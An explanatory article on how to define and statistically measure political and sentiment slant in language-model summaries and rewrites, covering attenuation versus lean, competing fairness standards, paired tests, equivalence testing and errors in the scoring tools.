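# Directional political and sentiment slant in language-model summaries and rewrites

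## What it means for a summary or rewrite to lean

Directional slant in language-model summaries and rewrites is a consistent tendency to shift the original text in one direction, either politically (left or right) or in tone (kinder or harsher). A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and people often use one to shorten or polish existing writing. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) list some large-scale uses of these models in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. YouTube summarizes videos from their transcripts, X adds explanations to users' posts, and LinkedIn offered for more than two years to improve members' posts before publication.

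A summary has to leave things out and a rewrite has to choose different words, so some change of meaning is unavoidable. Slant depends on whether those changes go in different directions or the same one.

### One review, four summaries

Here is an invented review of a kettle: "It boils fast and looks handsome on the counter. But the handle gets too hot to hold, the lid broke within a month, and the company ignored both my emails." A reader might score it 0.3 on a scale from 0 (wholly against the kettle) to 1 (wholly for it), with 0.5 as neutral. Below are four summaries a model might return, with invented scores on the same scale.

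| Summary | Text | Score | Signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Fast and handsome, but the handle overheats, the lid broke within a month and the company ignored emails. | 0.30 | 0 |
| Randomly wrong | Fast and handsome, but the handle broke within a week and the company ignored emails. | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Toned down | A fairly quick, presentable kettle with some handle, lid and service problems. | 0.40 | +0.10 |
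| Slanted | A fast, handsome kettle, though the handle can get warm. | 0.80 | +0.50 |

The review is the source and each summary is an output. The signed shift is the output's score minus the source's score, so a positive shift here means the summary is more favorable to the kettle than the review is. The scorer, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, assigns the scores.

The randomly wrong summary gets facts wrong in a way that happens to make the kettle look slightly worse. On another run, the same model might report that the company did reply, which would make the kettle look slightly better. Such shifts are random error because they vary from text to text or run to run and cancel out on average. A system can make many of these errors, and be a poor summarizer, without leaning.

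A lean is an average signed shift that differs from zero over many texts. A single summary, however slanted, therefore does not establish a lean. More important in practice, a lean can build up from outputs that each look reasonable. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about political writing by models, where each choice of wording is defensible and the bias is detectable only in aggregate.

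A model can often change the sentiment of what it summarizes and still lean only slightly, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, report how often a summary differs from its source in sentiment class (positive, neutral or negative). For GPT-3.5-turbo on news interviews, 24.8% of summaries did. Of all summaries, 14.2% were more positive than their source and 10.6% were more negative, a net shift of 3.6 percentage points toward positive.

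### How one system can be both more neutral and biased

The toned-down summary has a positive shift only because the review was negative to begin with. The same habit applied to a rave would give a negative shift. This is attenuation, a move toward neutral from either side. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it with a formula, in which *x* is the opinion in the source and *f(x)* the opinion in the output, both between 0 and 1:

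*f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν*

The number *m*, also between 0 and 1, is the weight the output gives to the original opinion, *x*. The remaining weight, 1 − *m*, goes to the system's neutral point, *ν*, which is the one opinion the system leaves unchanged. Subtracting *x* from the output's opinion gives the signed shift, (1 − *m*)(*ν* − *x*). Opinions away from *ν* move toward it in proportion to their distance from it.

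If *m* and *ν* are both 0.5, a critical review at 0.2 comes out at 0.35 and a favourable one at 0.8 comes out at 0.65. The shifts of +0.15 and −0.15 average to zero. This is attenuation, because both sides are toned down equally. If *ν* is 0.7 instead, the reviews come out at 0.45 and 0.75. The critical review has moved by +0.25 and the favourable one by only −0.05, for an average of +0.10. This is a lean, because the criticism is toned down more than the praise. The developer could still truthfully advertise that the system makes text more neutral, since both reviews are closer to the midpoint than before, but someone who complained that it favours praise would also be right.

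The perfectly centred system (*ν* = 0.5), which favours neither side, also produces an average shift of +0.10 when given reviews that average 0.3. A positive average over mostly negative sources therefore does not show whether a system favours the positive side. To find out, researchers have to balance the sources between the sides, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did in their experiments, or report each side separately. Real edits also need not follow a straight line, so Tsirtsis and colleagues fit curves to their data.

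### Routes by which meaning moves

The slanted kettle summary scores +0.50 mostly because it omits the broken lid and the ignored emails. It also changes "too hot to hold" to "can get warm". A check that catches one of these may miss the other, so it helps to distinguish omission from rewording.

Omission and emphasis together make up what media researchers call framing, and Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, apply the concept to model-written news summaries. Emphasis can shift a text without removing anything. Phan and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a speech was well received and contained controversial claims. Whichever half comes last leaves the stronger impression, though the words are the same. Neither omission nor emphasis requires a false statement, so fact-checking an output cannot rule out bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political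 bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided framing and selective evidence as bias even when the individual facts are correct.

Rewording can slant a text through many kinds of small substitutions. Phan and colleagues' taxonomy of 38 techniques in seven categories includes verbs that make a speaker sound more or less credible (one politician "noted", another "claimed"), hedges on only one side's facts, and sentences that omit the person responsible ("mistakes were made"). They built it to judge answers to political prompts, and some techniques, such as deflecting a criticism onto an opponent, are rarely relevant to summaries. Most of the techniques involving selection and word choice apply directly.

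False attribution keeps a view from the source but assigns it to the wrong person. Added material is content with no basis in the source. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) swapped a woman's name into a news article, and BART, an older summarization model, produced a summary that called her the company's first female executive, which the article did not state. Additions can be random errors, but they contribute to a lean when they favour one side more often than the other.

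When a source has many speakers, summaries can also show inclusion bias, which means leaving out some groups' views more often than others', or misrepresentation, which means including a view but stating it wrongly or crediting it to the wrong person. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) illustrates the difference with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo would rather have pastries. Leaving out Ringo is an omission, and it becomes inclusion bias if summaries regularly leave out speakers from his party. Swapping John's and Paul's positions is misrepresentation, even though the summary includes all three men.

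Steen and Markert define a summarizer as free of inclusion bias if two people equally prominent in an article have the same chance of appearing in its summary, whatever group they belong to. They measure bias by comparing the groups' odds of being mentioned. If a summarizer mentions 75% of the people from one group (odds of 3 to 1) and 60% from another (1.5 to 1), the odds ratio is 2. They subtract 1 so that an unbiased system scores 0, which gives this summarizer a score of 1.

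### Competing standards of a fair output

A signed shift uses the source as its zero point, which is one choice among several about what fairness requires. Suppose ten buyers review the kettle at equal length. Seven are critical, all because of the hot handle. Three are favourable, and each praises something different: the speed, the looks and the quietness. The source is 70% critical by length but contains one criticism and three points of praise, so it is unclear how critical the summary should be.

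The usual answer is the source's own balance, so seven critical sentences in ten. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) uses the same proportions in an example where a source split 0.7 to 0.3 needs a summary with the same split, and an even split counts as unfair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, call this "ratio fairness". In their tests, a group counts as under-represented only when its share of the summary falls below 80% of its share of the source. For the kettle, any summary that is 56% to 76% critical would pass.

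Equal space would give each side five sentences. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) traces this standard to the idea that justice should redress undeserved inequalities. The standard has some merit, since the size of each side depends on who bothers to post, and the smaller side may have equally good arguments. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defends a related goal, an answer that people on each side approve of equally, which gives the smaller side more than its proportional share. The paper concedes that equal approval is not always the right measure, and considers the objection that a question with a clear factual answer does not call for several perspectives. Phan and colleagues go further and list equal weight for unequal arguments as a form of bias.

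Steen and Markert object that equal representation forces a summarizer to counteract its source instead of reporting it. An even split moves the balance 20 points toward praise in the kettle case, and would move it 20 points toward criticism if the source were 70% favourable. Equal space is in effect complete attenuation, equivalent to the formula above with *m* at zero and *ν* at 0.5.

Which of two programs looks more biased can depend on the standard used to measure bias. Steen and Markert scored two deliberately crude programs on news articles in which 62% of the gendered words were male. One picked three sentences at random, and the other picked sentences to put men into sports stories and women into family stories. On a scale where zero means no bias, the random program scored 0.15 and the sexist one 0.02 when measured against equal mention of men and women. Measured against the proportions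 in the source, the random program scored 0.02 and the sexist one 0.10.

Even people who judge a summary against its source disagree about what to count. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, point out that proportional counting rewards repetition. To reach seven critical sentences in ten, the kettle summary would have to mention the hot handle seven times. Their alternative, Equal Coverage, requires that a sentence drawn at random from the summary be as likely to match a critical review as a favourable one. A summary with one sentence each on the handle, speed, looks and quietness meets this requirement. The handle sentence matches all seven critical reviews, so every review of either kind matches one sentence in four, even though three-quarters of the sentences are favourable. A reader would learn which opinion was common only from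 a phrase such as "most buyers", which Li and colleagues expect current models to supply.

Neutral wording is a different kind of standard because it sets no proportions. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, measure it as the percentage of sentences with neither positive nor negative sentiment. The sentence "Reviewers comment on the handle's temperature, the boiling speed, the appearance and the noise" would score very well on that measure without showing that seven customers were unhappy. Huang and colleagues also measured ratio fairness, equal space and two aspects of how summaries treat the people and organizations named. None of the three model families they tested (Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5) scored high on all five measures.

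The remaining standard is what a careful human would write. That person might open with the handle because it could burn someone, mention that most buyers complained about it, and cover the praise in a single clause. This is probably the standard most readers have in mind, but it is the hardest to define because it depends on judgments of importance that can't be made by counting reviews. Existing human summaries are an uncertain guide, because Zhang and colleagues found that human-written reference summaries also fell short of ratio fairness. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) ask what an ideal summary would contain and leave the question open. The earlier *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) describes both equal and proportional representation without recommending either.

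### A model's own opinions are a separate matter

Much research on political bias asks models for their views directly, often with a questionnaire, and usually finds that they answer left of centre. This does not show that their summaries lean left too, because a summarizer works under constraints that a respondent does not. Steen and Markert observe that the source limits which people and facts can appear, which might reduce how much new bias a model can introduce. A summary can still lean, because the model decides what to keep and how to phrase it. OpenAI's evaluation scores a model's expression of its own political opinions separately from lopsided coverage of other people's opinions.

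A model's stated opinions may not even predict its other stated opinions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and then asked them to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. The comparison covered eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most of them agreed most with centre and centre-right parties on the referenda. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes (rank correlation −0.25, *p* = 0.55), but this is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because a sample of eight models could reveal only a very strong one. The overall shift between the questionnaire and the referenda is better supported. Both tests asked models for a stance outright, which a request for a summary does not.

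*IssueBench* (2025) is closer to ordinary use, with about 2.5 million realistic requests for help with writing. It defines issue bias as a consistent tendency to express one stance on an issue. This definition covers only the output, with no source score to subtract, so *IssueBench* doesn't measure a signed shift either.

Tsirtsis and colleagues had five models, including gpt-5.6-luna and Gemma 3 12B, write statements of opinion on contested topics, and compared the scores with the average shift each model introduced when improving people's posts on the same topics. The correlation was 0.41, so opinion and editing are related, but the relationship accounts for only about a sixth of the variation. On atheism, the models wrote favourably when asked for an opinion but tended to push other people's posts against it.

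## Telling a consistent lean from random error

Since a model's opinions predict its edits only loosely, researchers have to measure the edits themselves. Each measured shift mixes any consistent tendency with the accidents of one text, one prompt and one run. A simple model separates these parts:

*d = L + t + p + e*

Here *d* is the signed shift of a single output, *L* is the lean, and *t* is the extra shift specific to a particular text. The effect of the prompt's wording is *p* ("summarize this" may give a different result from "list the main points"), and *e* is run-to-run noise, the variation when the same model gets the same text and prompt again. By definition *t*, *p* and *e* average to zero over all the texts, prompts and runs of interest, so averaging over enough of each leaves only *L*.

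### Large changes can hide a lean of zero

Studies often report how much summaries change a text without reporting the direction. To see what this loses, write *r* for the three random terms together. The squared shift is then *L*² + 2*Lr* + *r*². Over many outputs the middle term averages to zero, because *r* does, and the average of *r*² is the variance of the shifts. This leaves

*mean squared shift = L² + variance*

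Suppose one system moves every article 0.1 to the right. Its mean squared shift is 0.01, all of it due to lean. Another system moves half its articles 0.4 to the right and half 0.4 to the left. Its lean is zero, but its mean squared shift is 0.16, sixteen times as large, so it misinforms its readers more.

Any measure that ignores the direction of changes can't distinguish a consistent lean from random error. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) reports a "flip rate", the share of cases in which an investment decision changes when a summary replaces the original financial document. The flip rate doesn't include direction, but a plot of the direction of the changes showed that some models' summaries pushed decisions toward selling and others toward buying. Merging summaries from two models lowered the flip rate for one type of document from 31.5% to 25.6%, as one would expect if part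 of each model's lean was specific to that model.

### Why more runs cannot replace more texts

Suppose a researcher collects one summary for each of 100 news articles and scores each article and summary from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). The shift, which is the summary's score minus the article's, averages +0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error measures how far such an average typically falls from the true lean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of articles, or 0.40/√100 = 0.04. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.02 to 0.18. The interval excludes zero, which is evidence of a rightward lean, but the size of the lean is very uncertain. The lean also accounts for little of the shift in individual summaries, contributing 0.10² = 0.01 to a mean squared shift of 0.17.

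The variance of the shifts is 0.40², or 0.16. By summarizing the same articles again, the researcher can find out where it comes from. Say that 0.04 comes from differences between texts and 0.12 from differences between runs on the same text. Averaging *K* runs per text divides only the second part by *K*, so with *N* texts

*standard error = √[(0.04 + 0.12/K) / N]*

| Design | Outputs needed | Standard error |
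|---|---|---|
| 100 texts, 1 run each | 100 | 0.040 |
| 100 texts, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 0.023 |
| 100 texts, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.020 |
| 1,000 texts, 1 run each | 1,000 | 0.013 |

Ten runs per text cut the standard error to about 0.023, but more runs on the same 100 articles cannot reduce it below 0.020. If those articles happen to include unusually many about immigration, and the model shifts articles on that topic to the right, every rerun will contain the same sampling error, which only adding new articles can reduce.

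Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this split for tests in which models answer questions, and the same mathematics applies to summaries. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and criticizes studies that rerun a fixed set of questions and report only the spread between runs. That spread can be so small that dividing a difference by it gives a very large standardized effect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports one above 30 from three runs, on a scale where 0.8 usually counts as large, and warns against reading the number in the usual way.

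A similar mistake is to treat 1,000 outputs from 100 texts as 1,000 independent observations. In the example, this would give a standard error of 0.013 instead of the correct 0.023. Averaging the runs for each text first fixes this, as does using a "clustered" standard error, which accounts for similarity among observations from the same group. Articles from one newspaper also form a cluster, because they share a house style. Miller reports a reading test with many questions per passage where the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

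Repeated runs help more on some tasks than on others. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, noise between runs usually exceeds noise between questions, so averaging several runs helps. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that stronger models vary less from run to run, which would make reruns less useful for them. A small pilot can show whether reruns are useful for a particular summarizer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, in which a researcher compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between the samples is noise, since the true difference is zero. A null test can't detect a lean because both samples contain the same one.

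Researchers can also reduce variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Miller advises against this unless they are studying the low temperature itself. A model that softens a certain criticism in 60% of runs at its normal temperature might soften it every time at temperature zero. The test would then give a stable result that overstates how often users at the normal temperature get the softened version.

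### Prompts set another floor

The prompt term *p* behaves like the text term, but studies average over prompts far less often than over texts. Suppose the average shift varies across wordings of the request with a standard deviation of 0.05. A study with a single prompt then estimates the lean across prompts with a standard error of at least 0.05, whether it covers 100 articles or a million. Using five prompts would lower this minimum to 0.022.

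In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two model answers is better. He calculated 95% confidence intervals from one prompt and one model acting as judge. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of one arbitrary combination of prompt and judge. In his analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge contributed far more of the variance (44%) than prompt wording did (less than 0.5%).

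Whether *p* counts as error depends on the claim. A summarize button in a web browser always sends the same hidden prompt, so for someone auditing that button, the prompt's effect is part of the product's lean. Similar reasoning applies to texts. A newspaper checking last month's summaries of its own articles might care only about those articles, but almost every published claim about political lean concerns a wider population of texts. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US government's measurement agency in February 2026, separates a system's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that the second needs wider intervals.

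### Separating a lean from attenuation

Part of the text effect *t* is predictable, because the shift often depends on where the source began. Researchers can capture this by fitting a straight line to the scores:

*output = a + b × source*

The scale must have neutral at zero so that the intercept *a* is the expected score of a summary of a neutral source. The slope *b* is the share of a source's distance from neutral that the summary keeps. A faithful system has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A nonzero *a* indicates a lean, since summaries of neutral sources are then not neutral on average. A slope below 1 means that the system attenuates the source's slant, and a slope above 1 means that it exaggerates the slant.

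The review system described earlier, which kept half of each opinion and had its neutral point at 0.7, shows why centering matters. On the original scale from 0 to 1, its line is 0.35 + 0.5 × source. The even-handed version, with its neutral point at 0.5, has an intercept of 0.25, which might look like a lean. Subtracting 0.5 from every score changes the intercepts to 0.10 and 0, which are the average shifts the two systems produce on balanced sources. Testing for attenuation means checking whether the slope *b* differs from 1, whereas statistical software normally tests whether it differs from 0.

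In such a line, *a*/(1 − *b*) gives a system's neutral point, and 1 − *b* gives the strength of the pull toward it. For the slanted review system, the neutral point is 0.10/0.5 = 0.2, or 0.7 on the original scale. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) used these lines to study texts that six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, rewrote 50 times in succession. The pull was stronger on toxicity than on positivity. It was also stronger under looser instructions, such as "take inspiration from" a text instead of "rephrase" it. These slopes describe whole chains of rewrites, so they overstate the effect of a single rewrite.

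Some evidence concerns only the slope. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that training models on human preferences cut the variance of sentiment in their summaries by 30–40%. Attenuation narrows the spread in this way, but the average could still rise, fall or stay the same. A low slope can also come from random errors in scoring the sources, which pull *b* below 1 even for a faithful summarizer. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) warns that labeling errors can bias later statistics even when the labels look accurate.

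Fitting a single line can also misidentify which articles a lean affects. Suppose a summarizer leaves neutral articles alone, keeps 50% of a left-wing article's slant and keeps 90% of a right-wing article's. A left-wing article at −0.6 comes out at −0.30, and a right-wing one at +0.6 comes out at +0.54. The average shift for these two articles is +0.12, a lean to the right. A line through the two points has an intercept of 0.12, which wrongly suggests that neutral articles also shift right. Fitting separate slopes on each side of neutral gives 0.5 and 0.9, which shows that the system tones down left-wing articles much more than right-wing ones.

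Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, fitted two slopes to messages that models had polished, with the point where the slope changes estimated from the data. When Llama-3.1-8B did the polishing, the slope for toxicity was 0.59 among milder messages and 0.06 among more hostile ones, so the differences between hostile messages almost disappeared. Human readers rated the toxicity of one pair of comments at 0.17 and 0.89, and a classifier scored the polished versions at 0.04 and 0.01. By contrast, polishing raised signs of distress at every level, and most among calm messages. Describing that effect requires both the average, which rose, and the range, which shrank.

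Comparing results for left-leaning and right-leaning articles can reveal differences between products that look alike overall. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected three browsers' summaries of 13,777 US news articles in February and March 2026. All three browsers reduced ideological slant more often than they added it. But Microsoft Edge reduced it for 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Google Chrome reduced it for 28% of right-leaning articles and 30% of left-leaning ones, and Perplexity Comet for 19% and 21%, differences small enough to be chance.

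### Tests that use the pairing

Every output has its own source, so the natural tests use the difference in slant between the two. This removes the large variation in slant among the source articles. For example, six articles with shifts of +0.30, +0.25, +0.20, +0.15, +0.10 and −0.05 have an average shift of +0.158.

A sign-flip permutation test assumes that there is no lean and that each shift was equally likely to go either way. Six shifts allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs. Only four of these give an average at least as far from zero as the observed 0.158. They are the observed combination, the one with all six shifts positive, and the mirror images of both. The *p*-value, the probability of a result this extreme if there were no lean, is 4/64, or 0.0625. This is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though five of the six articles moved right.

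The Wilcoxon signed-rank test works similarly but replaces the sizes of the shifts with their ranks, from 1 for the smallest to 6 for the largest. The only negative shift has rank 1, and the *p*-value is again 0.0625. The two tests can give different results when a few shifts are very large. If the largest shift were 3.0 instead of 0.30, the average would rise to 0.61 but the ranks would not change.

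The way a shift is measured can decide the apparent direction of a lean. *CLEAR* (2025) measured sentiment in arguments that Llama 3.1 had rewritten to improve them. There were 335 negative shifts, 211 positive ones and 203 close to zero. The median change was −15%, but the mean was +629%. The mean is misleading because the study expressed each shift as a percentage of the source's own score. If a source scores 0.001 and its rewrite scores 0.05, the change is tiny but counts as +4,900%. Average sentiment fell slightly, from 0.132 to 0.114. A plain signed shift, output minus source, avoids the problem.

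When the score is a yes-or-no label, such as negative or not negative, McNemar's test applies. It ignores pairs whose label stayed the same and compares the number that changed in each direction. For example, Alessa and colleagues found that 14.2% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries were more positive and 10.6% were more negative. Their labels have three classes, so the closely related sign test is strictly the correct one, but the figures still illustrate the method. With 1,000 summaries, the comparison would be 142 against 106. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum, (142 − 106)²/248 = 5.2, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.02. With 500 summaries and the same percentages, the *p*-value would be about 0.11.

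Xia and colleagues found that summaries were less slanted than their sources, using Wilcoxon tests for graded scores and McNemar tests for binary ones. This result supports attenuation because it concerns the amount of slant. Their evidence about a lean comes from a separate comparison of left-leaning and right-leaning articles.

These simple tests assume that the pairs are independent. A mixed-effects model drops that assumption by estimating the parts of the signed-shift model together. It treats the quantities of interest, such as the lean and the source's political side, as fixed effects. It treats texts, newspapers and prompts as random effects, which are draws from a larger population, and estimates how much they vary. Xia and colleagues modeled each article as belonging to an outlet because three summaries of one article resemble one another, as do articles from one outlet. A mixed-effects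 model requires more assumptions about how the effects combine, and a random effect estimated from only two or three prompts is very unreliable.

### Many significant results need not share a direction

A study of five models on 20 topics can run 100 tests. If no lean exists anywhere, about five tests will still give *p*-values below 0.05 by chance. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant.

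*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines a related problem, whether newer versions of a model grade research proposals more harshly. On a specially constructed set of proposals, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 (*p* ≈ 0.045), but the difference was not significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across 11 tests. A broader set of proposals also failed to support the result, as the difference shrank by almost two-thirds and its confidence interval included zero.

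Corrections do not test whether the shifts share a direction. The usual tests are two-sided, so a shift to the left or to the right can count as significant. If all 20 topics showed significant shifts, ten in each direction, it would be true to report "significant political bias on every topic", but an overall lean would not follow. Zhang and Yang's results were also mixed in direction. After correction, two updates remained significant, both toward leniency, while the third had pointed toward strictness. This was enough to refute the belief that newer judges are always stricter, but Zhang and Yang do not conclude that they are typically more lenient.

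To establish an overall lean, a researcher has to average the signed shifts across topics and treat the topics as a sample. A crude version of this test counts how many topics shift in each direction. If 14 of 20 topics shift left, the two-sided *p*-value is 0.12, and if 15 do, it falls below 0.05. Strong evidence on each topic does not change these *p*-values, because the uncertainty comes from which topics the researcher chose.

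### Claiming that no meaningful lean exists

If the 100-article study had found an average shift of +0.01 with a standard error of 0.04, the result would be far from significant, but any system will show no significant lean if the study is small enough. The 95% interval would run from −0.07 to +0.09, which is compatible with no lean and also with one nearly as large as the original +0.10.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful lean. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest lean that would matter in practice, and must then reject both the hypothesis that the lean is at least that far to the left and the hypothesis that it is at least that far to the right. The method is therefore called two one-sided tests. At the 5% level, it is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 0.05,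 the 100-article study fails because its 90% interval runs from −0.06 to +0.08. A study of 1,000 articles with the same average would have an interval from −0.01 to +0.03 and would pass.

A lean can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two audio systems and found a 90% interval of +0.002 to +0.229 points for the difference. The interval excludes zero but lies within the paper's equivalence margin of 0.25, so the systems are treated as equivalent. Such cases become common in large studies. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) switched to equivalence testing because, with 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be significant.

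The choice of margin matters because almost any system will pass if the margin is wide enough. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points and also reported results for 3 and 7. Kaplan fixes the margin before seeing the data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* instead reports the narrowest margin its data would support and leaves readers to decide whether that is narrow enough. Zhang and Yang call such figures "exclusion bounds", a useful name because the figures show only which effects the data exclude.

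*Relative Bias* (2025) sets its margin by how much a group of baseline models differ, and compares a new model with their average. This can identify an outlier but cannot show that a model is neutral, because a left-leaning model would easily pass if the baseline models all leaned left too. Passing a test on the average shift also doesn't rule out attenuation. A system that made every article neutral would show no lean on balanced sources, so a claim of faithfulness also requires an equivalence test on the slope.

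### Comparing models with people

A signed shift counts every departure from the source, including those that any competent summarizer would make. Researchers can subtract these by using human summaries of the same sources as a baseline. If people's summaries of a set of reviews shift by +0.06 on average and a model's shift by +0.10, the model's excess is +0.04. This is again a paired test, in which the researcher subtracts the human shift from the model shift for each source and tests whether the differences average zero. *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (2024) applied this reasoning to Amazon reviews. Human summaries kept roughly the sentiment of the reviews, while those from the models of the time were too positive, so shortening the reviews did not by itself require the extra positivity.

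In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' revisions of their own essays with language models' revisions. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars, collected in 2021, along with experts' comments on each one. They gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku. To compare meanings, they converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. The students' revisions shifted their essays slightly and in varied directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction. The variety in the students' revisions makes it less likely that the experts' comments caused the models' shared direction.

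The direction here is in a general space of meaning, which has no political left-right axis. Sentiment shows why this matters, because in general revisions the models used 37–54% more positive words but also 24–38% more negative ones, making the essays more emotional in both directions. Calling this a lean toward positivity would require a signed score that weighs one increase against the other.

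The comparison also isn't quite even, because the students were revising their own work and were free to change their minds. The human revisions came from 86 different people, whose personal habits would tend to cancel, while each model applied its habits to all 86 essays. A single professional editor revising all the essays might also have moved them in a common direction. A fairer baseline would have several people each edit many of the same texts, to show how much individual editors lean.

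Where human versions are unavailable, mechanical rewording can serve as a partial control. Chen and Chen translated messages into German and back, which rewords them without trying to improve them. This changed 21% of the words and word fragments, and the classifier could still detect at least 89% of each social signal. Polishing by Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% and left only 42% of the toxicity signal, so rewording alone explains little of the loss.

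### A few models are a small sample

Testing one model on thousands of articles can measure its lean precisely, but it reveals little about models in general, because each model is only one observation for that broader claim. If leans were equally likely to go either way, three models would all agree on a direction one time in four, and five models one time in 16. Even unanimous agreement among five models therefore misses the usual 5% significance threshold. With so few models, the sizes of the leans are no more informative than their directions. For example, leans of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in three models average 0.10, but the 95% interval for the average across all models runs from −0.02 to +0.22, which includes zero.

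These calculations are optimistic because they assume that the models are independent, but developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school lessons and found that the models' ratings correlated more with one another than with those of human experts. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only about 15% of the error in predicting how much students learned. Most of the error was common to the models, so using more of them would have seemed to confirm the result while adding little new evidence.

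Researchers also choose models because they are popular, cheap or easy to run, so the models are not a random sample. For this reason, Messing treats models as fixed, and his estimates apply only to the ones he tested. Zhang and Yang write of their own study that "three transitions are not a population of drift." Xia and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to the three browsers as they worked during the collection period. Their data give strong evidence that Edge toned down right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones in early 2026, but not that AI summarizers in general do so, since the other two browsers showed no such difference on that measure.

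## When the measuring tool is wrong

Collecting more texts cannot fix a faulty scorer. For each pair, the scorer gives one number to the source and one to the output, and either can be wrong:

*measured shift = true shift + (error on output − error on source)*

Scoring errors cancel if they are the same size on the source and the output, and random errors average out over many pairs. Errors that depend on writing style remain, because the source is often an informal post with typos and the output is usually clean, formal prose. If a scorer rates formal prose 0.05 too far to the right, a perfectly faithful summarizer of informal posts will seem to lean right by 0.05.

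*PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of models' political values, provides an example of an error that might be constant. Its three judge models (Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet) scored responses on a scale where positive means left-leaning. Their average scores were 50.1 for a left-leaning response, −62.3 for a right-leaning one and 15.5 for a deliberately balanced one. Either the judges' neutral point was off center or the balanced response was less balanced than intended. A constant offset of 15.5 would make a neutral summary look left-leaning when scored on its own, but it would cancel in the signed shift. It could still distort the intercept of a fitted line, which indicates a lean only if neutral text scores zero.

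### How each kind of scorer goes wrong

An invented post reads, "lol this handle is a joke, burnt my hand TWICE", and a fairly faithful summary of it reads, "The handle gets hot enough to burn the user."

A word list scores a text by counting words that its compilers tagged as positive or negative. It ignores context, so it might count "lol" and "joke" as cheerful and rate a post containing them as happier than a summary that leaves them out. Formal writing also tends to have more nouns and adjectives and fewer pronouns and interjections, which could raise the count of both positive and negative words without any change of opinion. This may partly explain why Abdulhai and colleagues, using the NRC Lexicon word list, found more positive and more negative words in essays that models had revised.

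A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labeled. If it has learned to treat capitals and slang as signs of anger, it might rate the summary as milder than the post, which is the opposite of the word list's error. Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, had GPT-4o rewrite informal text in a formal style and checked the sentiment with a classifier. The classifier registered a change in 14% of general texts and 24.5% of social media and chat messages. Among the social messages, 37 changes were negative and 12 positive, but among live reactions to events, 16 were negative and 24 positive. Yu and colleagues interpret the changes as real softening, since formal language avoids emotional words. However, the classifier was their only measure of sentiment, so some of the changes could be misreadings of formal prose.

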